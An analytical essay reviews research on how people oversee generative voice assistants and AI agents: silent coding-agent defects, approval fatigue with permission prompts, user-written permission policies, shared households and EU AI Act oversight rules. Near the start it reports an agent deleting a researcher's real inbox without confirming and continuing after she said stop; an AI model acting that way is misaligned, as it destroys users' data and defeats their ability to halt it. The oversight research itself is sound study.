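These examples follow from how the products work. Nobody seems to have traced an expectation learned on Siri or Alexa through all three steps.

Command-based voice assistants were easy to interrupt because "Alexa, stop" ran fixed code and there was rarely more than one action to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. An LLM may not respond to "stop" as the user intends unless developers connect the word to ordinary code.

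### Where checking breaks down

The most detailed record of people trying to catch an agent's mistakes comes from programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that everyone had to run. In another two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was correct. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

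Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had usually done some checking. One task was to total a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not have revealed this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. The 43 misses show where people got stuck:

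| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as telling the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Two-thirds of the misses happened because nobody had tested a specific requirement. Users may have to question a result to notice a silent error, and people who expect failures to be obvious have little reason to do that.

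An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds for household assistants, a generative assistant's few visible failures won't keep its owner alert for long.

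More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. At home, too, people may more easily catch an assistant's mistakes about things they know, such as their own plans for Friday, than mistakes in its advice about a medicine, which they may have no way to judge.

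### Does it help to know how the system works?

Understanding how a system works should help people oversee it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who only knew how to operate it.

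Rismani and colleagues tested whether this was also true of an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about such assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for an invented customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, generated by a version of GPT-3.5. Participants could insert one or ignore them all, edit anything in the letter, and type instructions to steer later suggestions. The researchers had the software add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

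Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that added an explanation of how the assistant worked, meant to give them a structural mental model. The longer video explained that an LLM generates the suggestions, that the software then filters them, and that different opening sentences lead to different suggestions.

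The researchers expected the people who saw the longer video to steer the assistant more actively, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters. These people did understand the system better, but Grammarly, a writing checker, found more spelling, grammar and punctuation mistakes per word in their letters (*d* = 0.67). If the error rates follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random letter from the longer-video group would have a higher error rate than a random letter from the other group about 68 times in 100.

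| Measure (group average) | How to use it | Also how it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz about the assistant, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 | *p* = 0.002 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | Not significant |
| Share of the letter the participant typed | 61% | 58% | Not significant |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% | *r* = 0.25, *p* = 0.084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | *r* = 0.35, *p* = 0.015 |
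| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | *d* = 0.60, *p* = 0.022 |

Here *r* is an effect size based on ranks, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the video had no effect. The ease-of-use result did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they tested five ratings.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures of control, which included how often people requested suggestions, edited them and wrote instructions. Their letters were about equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone. Both groups also chose faulty suggestions less often than the 40 per cent expected from picking at random.

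Most participants told interviewers they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Some said they avoided those suggestions, and others said they accepted them and corrected the mistakes afterwards. So participants had more trouble keeping mistakes out of the letter than noticing that the assistant made them.

A pilot with eight people found the opposite of the main experiment, with mistakes in 22 per cent of the suggestions accepted by the how-to group and 11 per cent of those accepted by the group that also learned how the assistant worked. The researchers used the pilot's effect size, 0.83, to decide how many people to recruit. The pilot was too small to outweigh the main experiment, but because the effect changed direction between the two, it would be unwise to rely on it until someone repeats the study.

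The group that saw the shorter video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the longer one). When Rismani and colleagues included native language in their analysis, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (*p* = 0.073). They did not report the same analysis for the total number of mistakes in the letters. The longer video may also have tired people. Everyone who saw the shorter one correctly answered a question about whether the assistant relied on AI, but a fifth of the other group got it wrong, perhaps because they misread the question.

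Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a possible explanation, with people relying too much on the assistant when they felt they understood it. The kind of mistake may also matter, because LLMs rarely make grammar mistakes unless asked to, so learning how an LLM continues a text gives people little reason to look for them. What the drivers learned helped them predict when cruise control would behave badly, but the writers learned only where suggestions came from, not what could be wrong with them.

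The experiment is reasonable evidence that an accurate explanation doesn't automatically improve oversight. It is much weaker evidence that understanding makes people careless. It can't show that long-time Alexa owners are better off with their old mental models, because the researchers chose participants with few existing ideas about writing assistants and didn't compare them by their use of voice assistants.

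### Asking for permission

Many agents pause before an action and ask the user to approve or refuse it, so the user can notice a problem, question it and intervene before it causes harm. Most of the data on how people use these prompts comes from programmers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless.

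Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, a research company replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

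The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain unless many of the testers weren't reading the prompts.

People may not realise how little they read. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the question, 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully. Anthropic tested different people, so we can't tell from the two figures how much anyone overestimated their own care.

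Reading approval prompts carefully may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The researchers examined 290 reports of problems and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

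People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual actions. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of proposed plans and 3 per cent of requests to take individual actions. A plan lets the user judge several steps against the original goal. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

Experienced programmers supervise agents differently from new users. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports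 that they step in when something seems unusual. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, though people who keep using an agent may also differ from those who give up.

Monitoring an AI agent is harder through a smart speaker. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Someone booking a table by voice can state limits and answer a final question, but can't see the assistant comparing restaurants. To review the result, they have to open an app or an email, which defeats much of the purpose of using a speaker.

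### When the users are not programmers

Yan studied 113 American adults from outside the software industry, who are closer to the typical owner of a smart speaker. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as offering to read the user's bank transactions to help with the travel budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

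One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unnecessary ones, so they could often tell the difference. The 40 per cent includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88 per cent of the group approved and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the figure falls to 32 per cent. About a third of the group still let the assistant read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

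Another group of 35 wrote rules in advance. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never do it. They blocked 40 per cent of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60 per cent for the people who decided on each action individually.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of these 140 rules, which left the decision for later. When the assistant asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time. Yan can't say why this rate was so high. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. In a third group, an AI model reviewed each action first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. This group approved 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions.

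All three groups reported feeling highly in control. But no real money or messages were involved, and participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to prompts after seeing dozens of them over a month. It also can't separate the effect of writing rules from other differences between the groups, because Yan assigned people at random at first but then recruited more for the rules group alone.

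Participants were not compared by their experience with Alexa or Siri. Someone who expects an assistant to do only what they named might be shocked when it asks to read their bank statements, and refuse. Or they might assume the request is a necessary part of the job, because their old assistant never asked for anything it didn't need. Expectations from older assistants could therefore make people stricter or more lenient when an assistant asks permission, but they are more likely to cause harm when it doesn't ask.

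### One home, several users

Research on prompts assumes that the person supervising an assistant chose to use it, but in a shared home, only one person may have made that choice. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains that when someone switches a home to Gemini, it becomes available to everyone there immediately. Every compatible speaker and display then uses it, including devices the household adds later, and older devices switch automatically if they become compatible. The home can't go back to Google Assistant.

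Suppose a woman accepts the upgrade in the Google Home app while her husband is at work. That evening he says "Hey Google, set an alarm for six" and gets an answer from an LLM. She has seen Google's introduction to the new assistant and agreed to its notices. His only signs of the change may be a new voice or an unusually chatty reply. Even after years of using the old assistant perfectly, he might not know that he should check the new one's answers.

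Users can find out whether they are talking to Google Assistant or Gemini by asking it or by looking in the app's settings. The voice names are also a clue, since Google Assistant's are colours, such as "Red", and Gemini's include plants, such as "Pothos". These checks are easy for someone who already suspects a change, but little help to a visiting grandmother who just wants the weather forecast.

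Some settings also apply to the whole home or let one person control what others can do. The choice of voice applies to all the home's speakers and displays. If the household pays for voice search of security camera footage, the home's managers decide whether guests and children can use it. By default, Google filters sensitive topics from its answers to guests. Anyone in the room may be able to spot a wrong answer, but correcting its cause can require access to the app or help from whoever manages the home.

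People who share a home also bring different habits to a new assistant. A teenager who uses ChatGPT every day may immediately ask follow-up questions, while a parent continues with short commands. The teenager could warn the parent that the new assistant makes things up. But the parent could also watch it handle the teenager's difficult questions and conclude that they can trust it with their own. No published study seems to have followed a household through the switch to a generative assistant to see which happens more often.

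### What the EU's oversight rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

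Under the EU AI Act, overseeing an AI system depends partly on having an accurate mental model of it. *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

Formally meeting these requirements could be much easier than making oversight work. The 2025 paper on compliance covers tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that users have a button to refuse an action, but finding out whether they press it when they should would take an experiment like Anthropic's.

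The EU AI Act splits responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the "deployer" that uses it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the provider must build in controls such as a stop button, while the deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity".

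Someone using Alexa+ or Gemini for Home to control the lights or book dinner therefore has no duty under these rules to oversee the assistant. Amazon and Google normally wouldn't have to meet Article 14's design requirements for this use either, because it isn't high-risk. The rules could still protect the same person when a bank uses AI to assess their loan application, but the bank would have to appoint someone to oversee that system.

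A medical product that talks to patients at home could be a harder case. If the Act classified it as high-risk, its provider would have to design it for effective oversight. The patient would then have the controls, but the Act's duty to assign a trained overseer would not apply to them, because a patient using the product privately would not be a deployer.

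## Changing the product or changing the expectation

The law leaves home users to oversee their own assistants, so they depend heavily on how companies design and describe these products. A company can change the assistant so that an old expectation holds again, or try to correct the expectation. The table matches the main proposals to the expectations people learned from command-based assistants.

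| Remedy | Old expectation it concerns | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for simple commands | The right words give the same result | No controlled test; reviewers still found failures |
| Fixed checks on proposed actions | It does only what was named; when it fails, you can tell | Apparently untested with household users |
| New name or voice | None in particular | Apparently untested as a correction |
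| Description of ability | It does a short list of things; when it fails, you can tell | Changed ratings; a warm description also lengthened conversations |
| Examples of requests | It does a short list of things | Changed ratings only |
| Spoken uncertainty | When it fails, you can tell | Older adults distrusted bare percentages; worded doubt reduced overreliance in one experiment |
| Spoken reasons for an action | It does only what was named; each request stands alone | Changed ratings only |
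| Confirmation before important steps | It does only what was named | Changes behaviour, but less as prompts pile up |

Nobody seems to have compared how well any of these remedies works for long-time Alexa or Siri owners and for newcomers.

### A separate model for commands

Anish Kattukaran, the chief product officer of Google Home and Nest, said in autumn 2025 that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times", according to Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over*. LLMs tend to overinterpret such commands, so Google planned to use separate models in Gemini for Home. Saying "Hey Google" would start a pared-down Gemini for timers, lights, music and quick web searches. Saying "Hey Google, let's chat" would open Gemini Live, a conversational mode that makes fuller use of the LLM.

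Google could also have kept repairing Google Assistant. In Android Authority's *How Google plans to fix its smart home mess* (2025), Kattukaran described a choice between adding more "band-aid" fixes to ten-year-old technology and starting over with Gemini. Many existing users would have been content with the fixes, but Google thought the smart home would stop improving if it chose them.

A restricted model has some advantages for commands. It has fewer wrong functions to choose from, and developers can set a low temperature without making conversations duller. But it still works by prediction, and ten successes in a row are only limited evidence that it is reliable. An assistant that gets 97 per cent of commands right will get ten in a row right about 74 per cent of the time.

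The early results fell well short of Kattukaran's standard. A reviewer for Android Authority found that Gemini correctly carried out multi-part requests "about half of the time". When asked to turn off a light and give the weather forecast, it refused to give the forecast. Keverenge still called simple tasks such as timers and bedroom lights "recurring headaches" in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (November 2026). Neither the reviewers nor owners can tell which model is at fault.

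That uncertainty is the main drawback of the split. Users might assume that plain "Hey Google" reaches something like the old assistant, but Google also suggests using it to ask why a dishwasher isn't draining, or what to cook with bread, tomatoes and cheese. After the same voice has turned off the lights correctly for 200 evenings, someone could trust its advice about the dishwasher, even though success with the lights is no evidence that the advice is right, whichever model gives it.

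The split could also hide new abilities. Gemini Live needs a subscription and doesn't run on older devices such as the original Google Home and Home Mini, so "let's chat" may work on one speaker in a home but not on another. Even where it works, people may not use it. Most of the Baltimore homes never tried the similar phrase that opened ChatGPT.

Follow-up questions could cause trouble too. In some of Google's examples for the ordinary mode, the user asks for an artist's three best songs and then has to say "Hey Google" again before "play the first one". A user who leaves out the wake phrase may get no response and conclude that the assistant still treats each request separately. A different sound for each mode would at least let users know which one they had reached.

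### Fixed checks on what the model proposes

Developers can also let one LLM handle everything and put ordinary code between its proposals and the house. Thalberg's request for a lamp, which Alexa+ took to be about the heating, shows how this might work:

1. The LLM writes a request to raise the temperature in the living room.
2. A rule compares the request with the user's words. The user named a lamp that is on the household's list, but the request doesn't involve any lamp.
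3. The program blocks the request and plays a fixed question, such as "Did you want to change the heating?"
4. If a request passes, the program runs it and waits for the device to report its new state.
5. A template turns that report into the spoken confirmation, so the LLM has no part in writing it.

The rule at step 2 makes the assistant more likely to do only what the user named. Step 5 restores the old meaning of "OK" by making the word depend on the result of the code again. Developers could also add a spending limit, a code for unlocking the door, or a direct connection between the word "stop" and the program that runs the actions.

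Strict rules would remove some of what makes generative assistants useful. A rule that required users to name the device would have stopped Alexa+ from turning on the fan in Wroclawski's damp bathroom. Rules also miss mistakes that look valid. A booking at the wrong restaurant still includes a real restaurant, a date and a number of guests.

Suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 actions and 30 are wrong (again, the figures are invented). A check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 2 per cent of the right ones. It stops 24 wrong actions and about 19 right ones, and lets six wrong ones through. At 20 requests a day, the household would hear slightly less than one extra question a day, and almost half of those questions would be unnecessary, but only a fifth as many wrong actions would be carried out.

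It is unclear whether real checks do this well. Anthropic's automated check caught most of the dangerous commands planted in its experiment, but a booking at the wrong restaurant is much harder to recognise as a mistake than a command that deletes files.

### Telling people what to expect

Google tries to correct old expectations in its advertising. It tells customers to "use conversation, not commands" and says they no longer have to remember device names. This is useful for someone who still turns off every light and then turns the office lights back on. But the advice doesn't cover failures, and Google said at launch that the request to leave the office lights on "just works". Google PAIR gives designers more balanced advice in *Set the right expectations*, which recommends being open about both abilities and limits, because people who don't overtrust a product at first may use it more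 in the long run.

Even a one-line description can change what people think of an assistant. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip from Montreal by typing to what they believed was a chatbot. Each participant first read a description comparing the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, except for one group that read no description. The chatbot was actually one of five trained customer service workers, who didn't know what the participant had read.

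The researchers analysed data from 140 people in this experiment. A separate group of 80 only read a description and rated how likely they were to try the bot. All ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
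| Willingness to try it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected little were pleasantly surprised, but people who had only read an unflattering description of the bot didn't want to try it. The old Alexa's reputation may have the same effect as the "toddler" label. Owners with low expectations could be the most delighted by Alexa+ but also the least likely to find out what it can do.

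These results don't show that honest descriptions work, because people rated the bot highest under the least accurate label. The hidden workers were equally capable under every label, and people in a second experiment who had read no description judged the bot about as competent as a recent graduate. Yet those who had read "toddler" rated their intention to keep using it at 4.42 on average, compared with 3.35 among those who had read "trained professional".

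Khadpe and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour and found no significant difference between descriptions in the kinds of words people used. But people wrote more when the description was warm (the toddler or the professional), averaging 101 words compared with 82, and chatted for about four minutes longer. The researchers did not test whether anyone checked the travel plans more carefully. They also left open how experience with similar technology affects people's response to a description. A company would need to know this before relying on a description to change what Alexa owners expect.

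Stating an accuracy figure is more honest than calling a capable system a toddler. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. In early tests, people expected it to be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers deliberately set its accuracy at 50 per cent. They prepared people for this in three ways:

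- a gauge that showed the 50 per cent figure
- four example sentences with the assistant's verdict on each, including a likely meeting request that it missed
- a slider for choosing between more missed requests and more false highlights

In the first experiment, with 116 people, those who saw the gauge expected an accuracy of about 68 per cent, still much higher than the correct figure they had just read. Those who didn't see it expected 79 per cent. If a number on a screen only partly corrects people's expectations, a notice in an app is unlikely to undo ten years of experience. People who saw the examples felt they understood the assistant better (5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44), but the researchers didn't test whether they did.

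In the second experiment, 325 people worked through 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, each of which made ten mistakes. The first version highlighted eight sentences wrongly and missed two requests, while the second highlighted two wrongly and missed eight. People estimated the first version's accuracy at 71 per cent and the second's at 58 per cent. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because people can ignore a false highlight with almost no effort but have to add a missed request to the calendar by hand. They don't expect the same preference where mistakes are costly, such as an unwanted purchase.

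Preparation made a significant difference only for the version that missed more requests. Average acceptance of that version rose from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7, and satisfaction from 3.86 to 4.43. People who had been prepared minded the assistant's mistakes less, but they did not handle the emails significantly more accurately or quickly, so the preparation helped the company more than the user.

The slider had the clearest effect of the three methods, but this comparison involved only 18 people who used it and 23 who had no preparation. The researchers had already decided which version each person would get, so the slider apparently affected only how people felt.

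### Examples, names and voices

Google's help page gives many examples, such as finding a song by describing a scene from a film, or setting a reminder to book brunch a month before Mother's Day. These address the belief that an assistant does only a short list of things, but they could also leave users believing in a slightly longer list, as the weekly flyer did for one man in the assisted living community.

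All of Google's examples are requests that should succeed. Kocielnik and colleagues included one that their assistant got wrong, and a speaker's instructions could also include a failure. "I can book through OpenTable, but not through other services" would have explained Del Rey's failed sushi booking. Stating a specific limit like this is probably more useful than explaining language models in general. Such explanations can backfire, as one seemed to in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues.

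People can tell from a new name or voice that something has changed, but not what. A new voice has the advantage that everyone in the home hears it, including those who never saw the notice in the app. But companies tend to choose more natural voices for new assistants, and these could encourage people to expect human judgement. The experiment proposed earlier, which presents the same software under an old and a new name, would show whether either change helps.

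### Admitting doubt and giving reasons

An assistant can also warn people when they need it by expressing doubt about a particular answer. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, such wording lowered people's confidence in the answer. *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which LLMs' expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance.

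Their own study suggests the wording matters. They showed storyboards to 23 people aged 65 to 78, all but one in couples where one partner had mild cognitive impairment. In the storyboards, an imaginary home robot did something such as reminding someone to stretch or warning of smoke in the kitchen, and then explained why. The explanation drew on an earlier conversation, a sensor reading, what the person had been doing, or just the system's confidence, as in "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke in the kitchen."

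The confidence scores got the fewest positive ratings for both reminders and emergencies. One woman wanted to know what a figure of 92 per cent was based on. Another participant thought the robot sounded overconfident, although the number was meant to express some doubt. These participants were more inclined to distrust the scores, whereas designers often worry that people will trust such figures too much.

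The study can't show that numbers were the problem, because the explanations with numbers were also the only ones that gave no evidence about the home. One participant suggested a better alert for a high heart rate, in which the robot would say that the watch had given trouble before, admit that it might be wrong and ask, "do you feel okay?" That wording would give the listener a reason for the doubt and an easy way to check. Nobody tested it, and the participants were discussing drawings, so we don't know how they would have responded to a real alert.

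For routine reminders, participants most liked explanations that referred to earlier conversations. These explanations might also help correct the belief that each request stands alone. Someone who hears "because you mentioned feeling sore yesterday" learns that the assistant stored a remark and acted on it, and can object. But most participants took such references as a sign of care, so they might not think to look for other stored remarks.

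A larger experiment separated the evidence in an explanation from its tone. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) recruited 140 Americans with an average age of 66, most of whom had used voice assistants. Participants watched and listened to a fictional assistant called Robin explain its reminders and emergency alerts to an older man. Robin was warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved, depending on the group, but gave the same facts. On rubbish day, the warm Robin might say that "a reminder now might be helpful", while the blunt one told the man to take the bin out now.

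The warm version got higher ratings than the blunt one for trust, willingness to rely on it and four other measures, but not for intelligence. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the warm version would give the higher trust rating about 67 times in 100, counting ties as half. Warmth made people more willing to rely on Robin without giving them any better reason to. That might help someone who ignores useful reminders, but it would make matters worse for someone who already trusts it too much.

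*Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports median trust ratings of 3.75 out of 5 for the warm version and 3.35 for the blunt one. It appears to describe 70 of the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper also concludes that warmth mattered less in emergencies, but the analysis of all 140 people found no reliable difference between emergencies and routine reminders.

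In emergencies, explanations based on current sensor readings scored 0.25 points higher for trust and 0.36 higher for reliance, on five-point scales, than explanations based on past conversations. For routine reminders, there was no significant difference. A sensor reading is a more sensible reason to trust an alert than a kind tone, since a person can check the stove. But participants only rated what they saw, and the experiment didn't test whether they could tell a justified alert from a false one.

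### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks before it books or buys something comes closer to doing only what its user has named, because the user gets to approve what it has added. There is better evidence that this changes behaviour, since people asked about each action do refuse some of the unwanted ones. But every question takes time, so a designer has to decide which actions are worth one. Asking saves time on average when

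$$p \times q \times H > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the user will catch the mistake if asked, $H$ is the time it would take to fix the mistake, and $c$ is the time it takes to answer the question.

Suppose 3 per cent of proposed actions are wrong and answering a confirmation question takes six seconds. If a wrong song wastes 30 seconds, asking first would save less than one second on average, even if the user caught every mistake. A wrong restaurant booking might waste an hour. If the user catches 60 per cent of mistakes, the refusal rate when people judged each action separately in Yan's experiment, asking about the booking saves about 65 seconds on average, far more than the six it takes to answer.

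If the user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were late in a session, and catches only 5 per cent, the same question saves 5.4 seconds and is no longer worth asking. These rates come from different people doing different tasks, so the result is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that asking before every song could make users too inattentive for the assistant's question about the restaurant to be useful.
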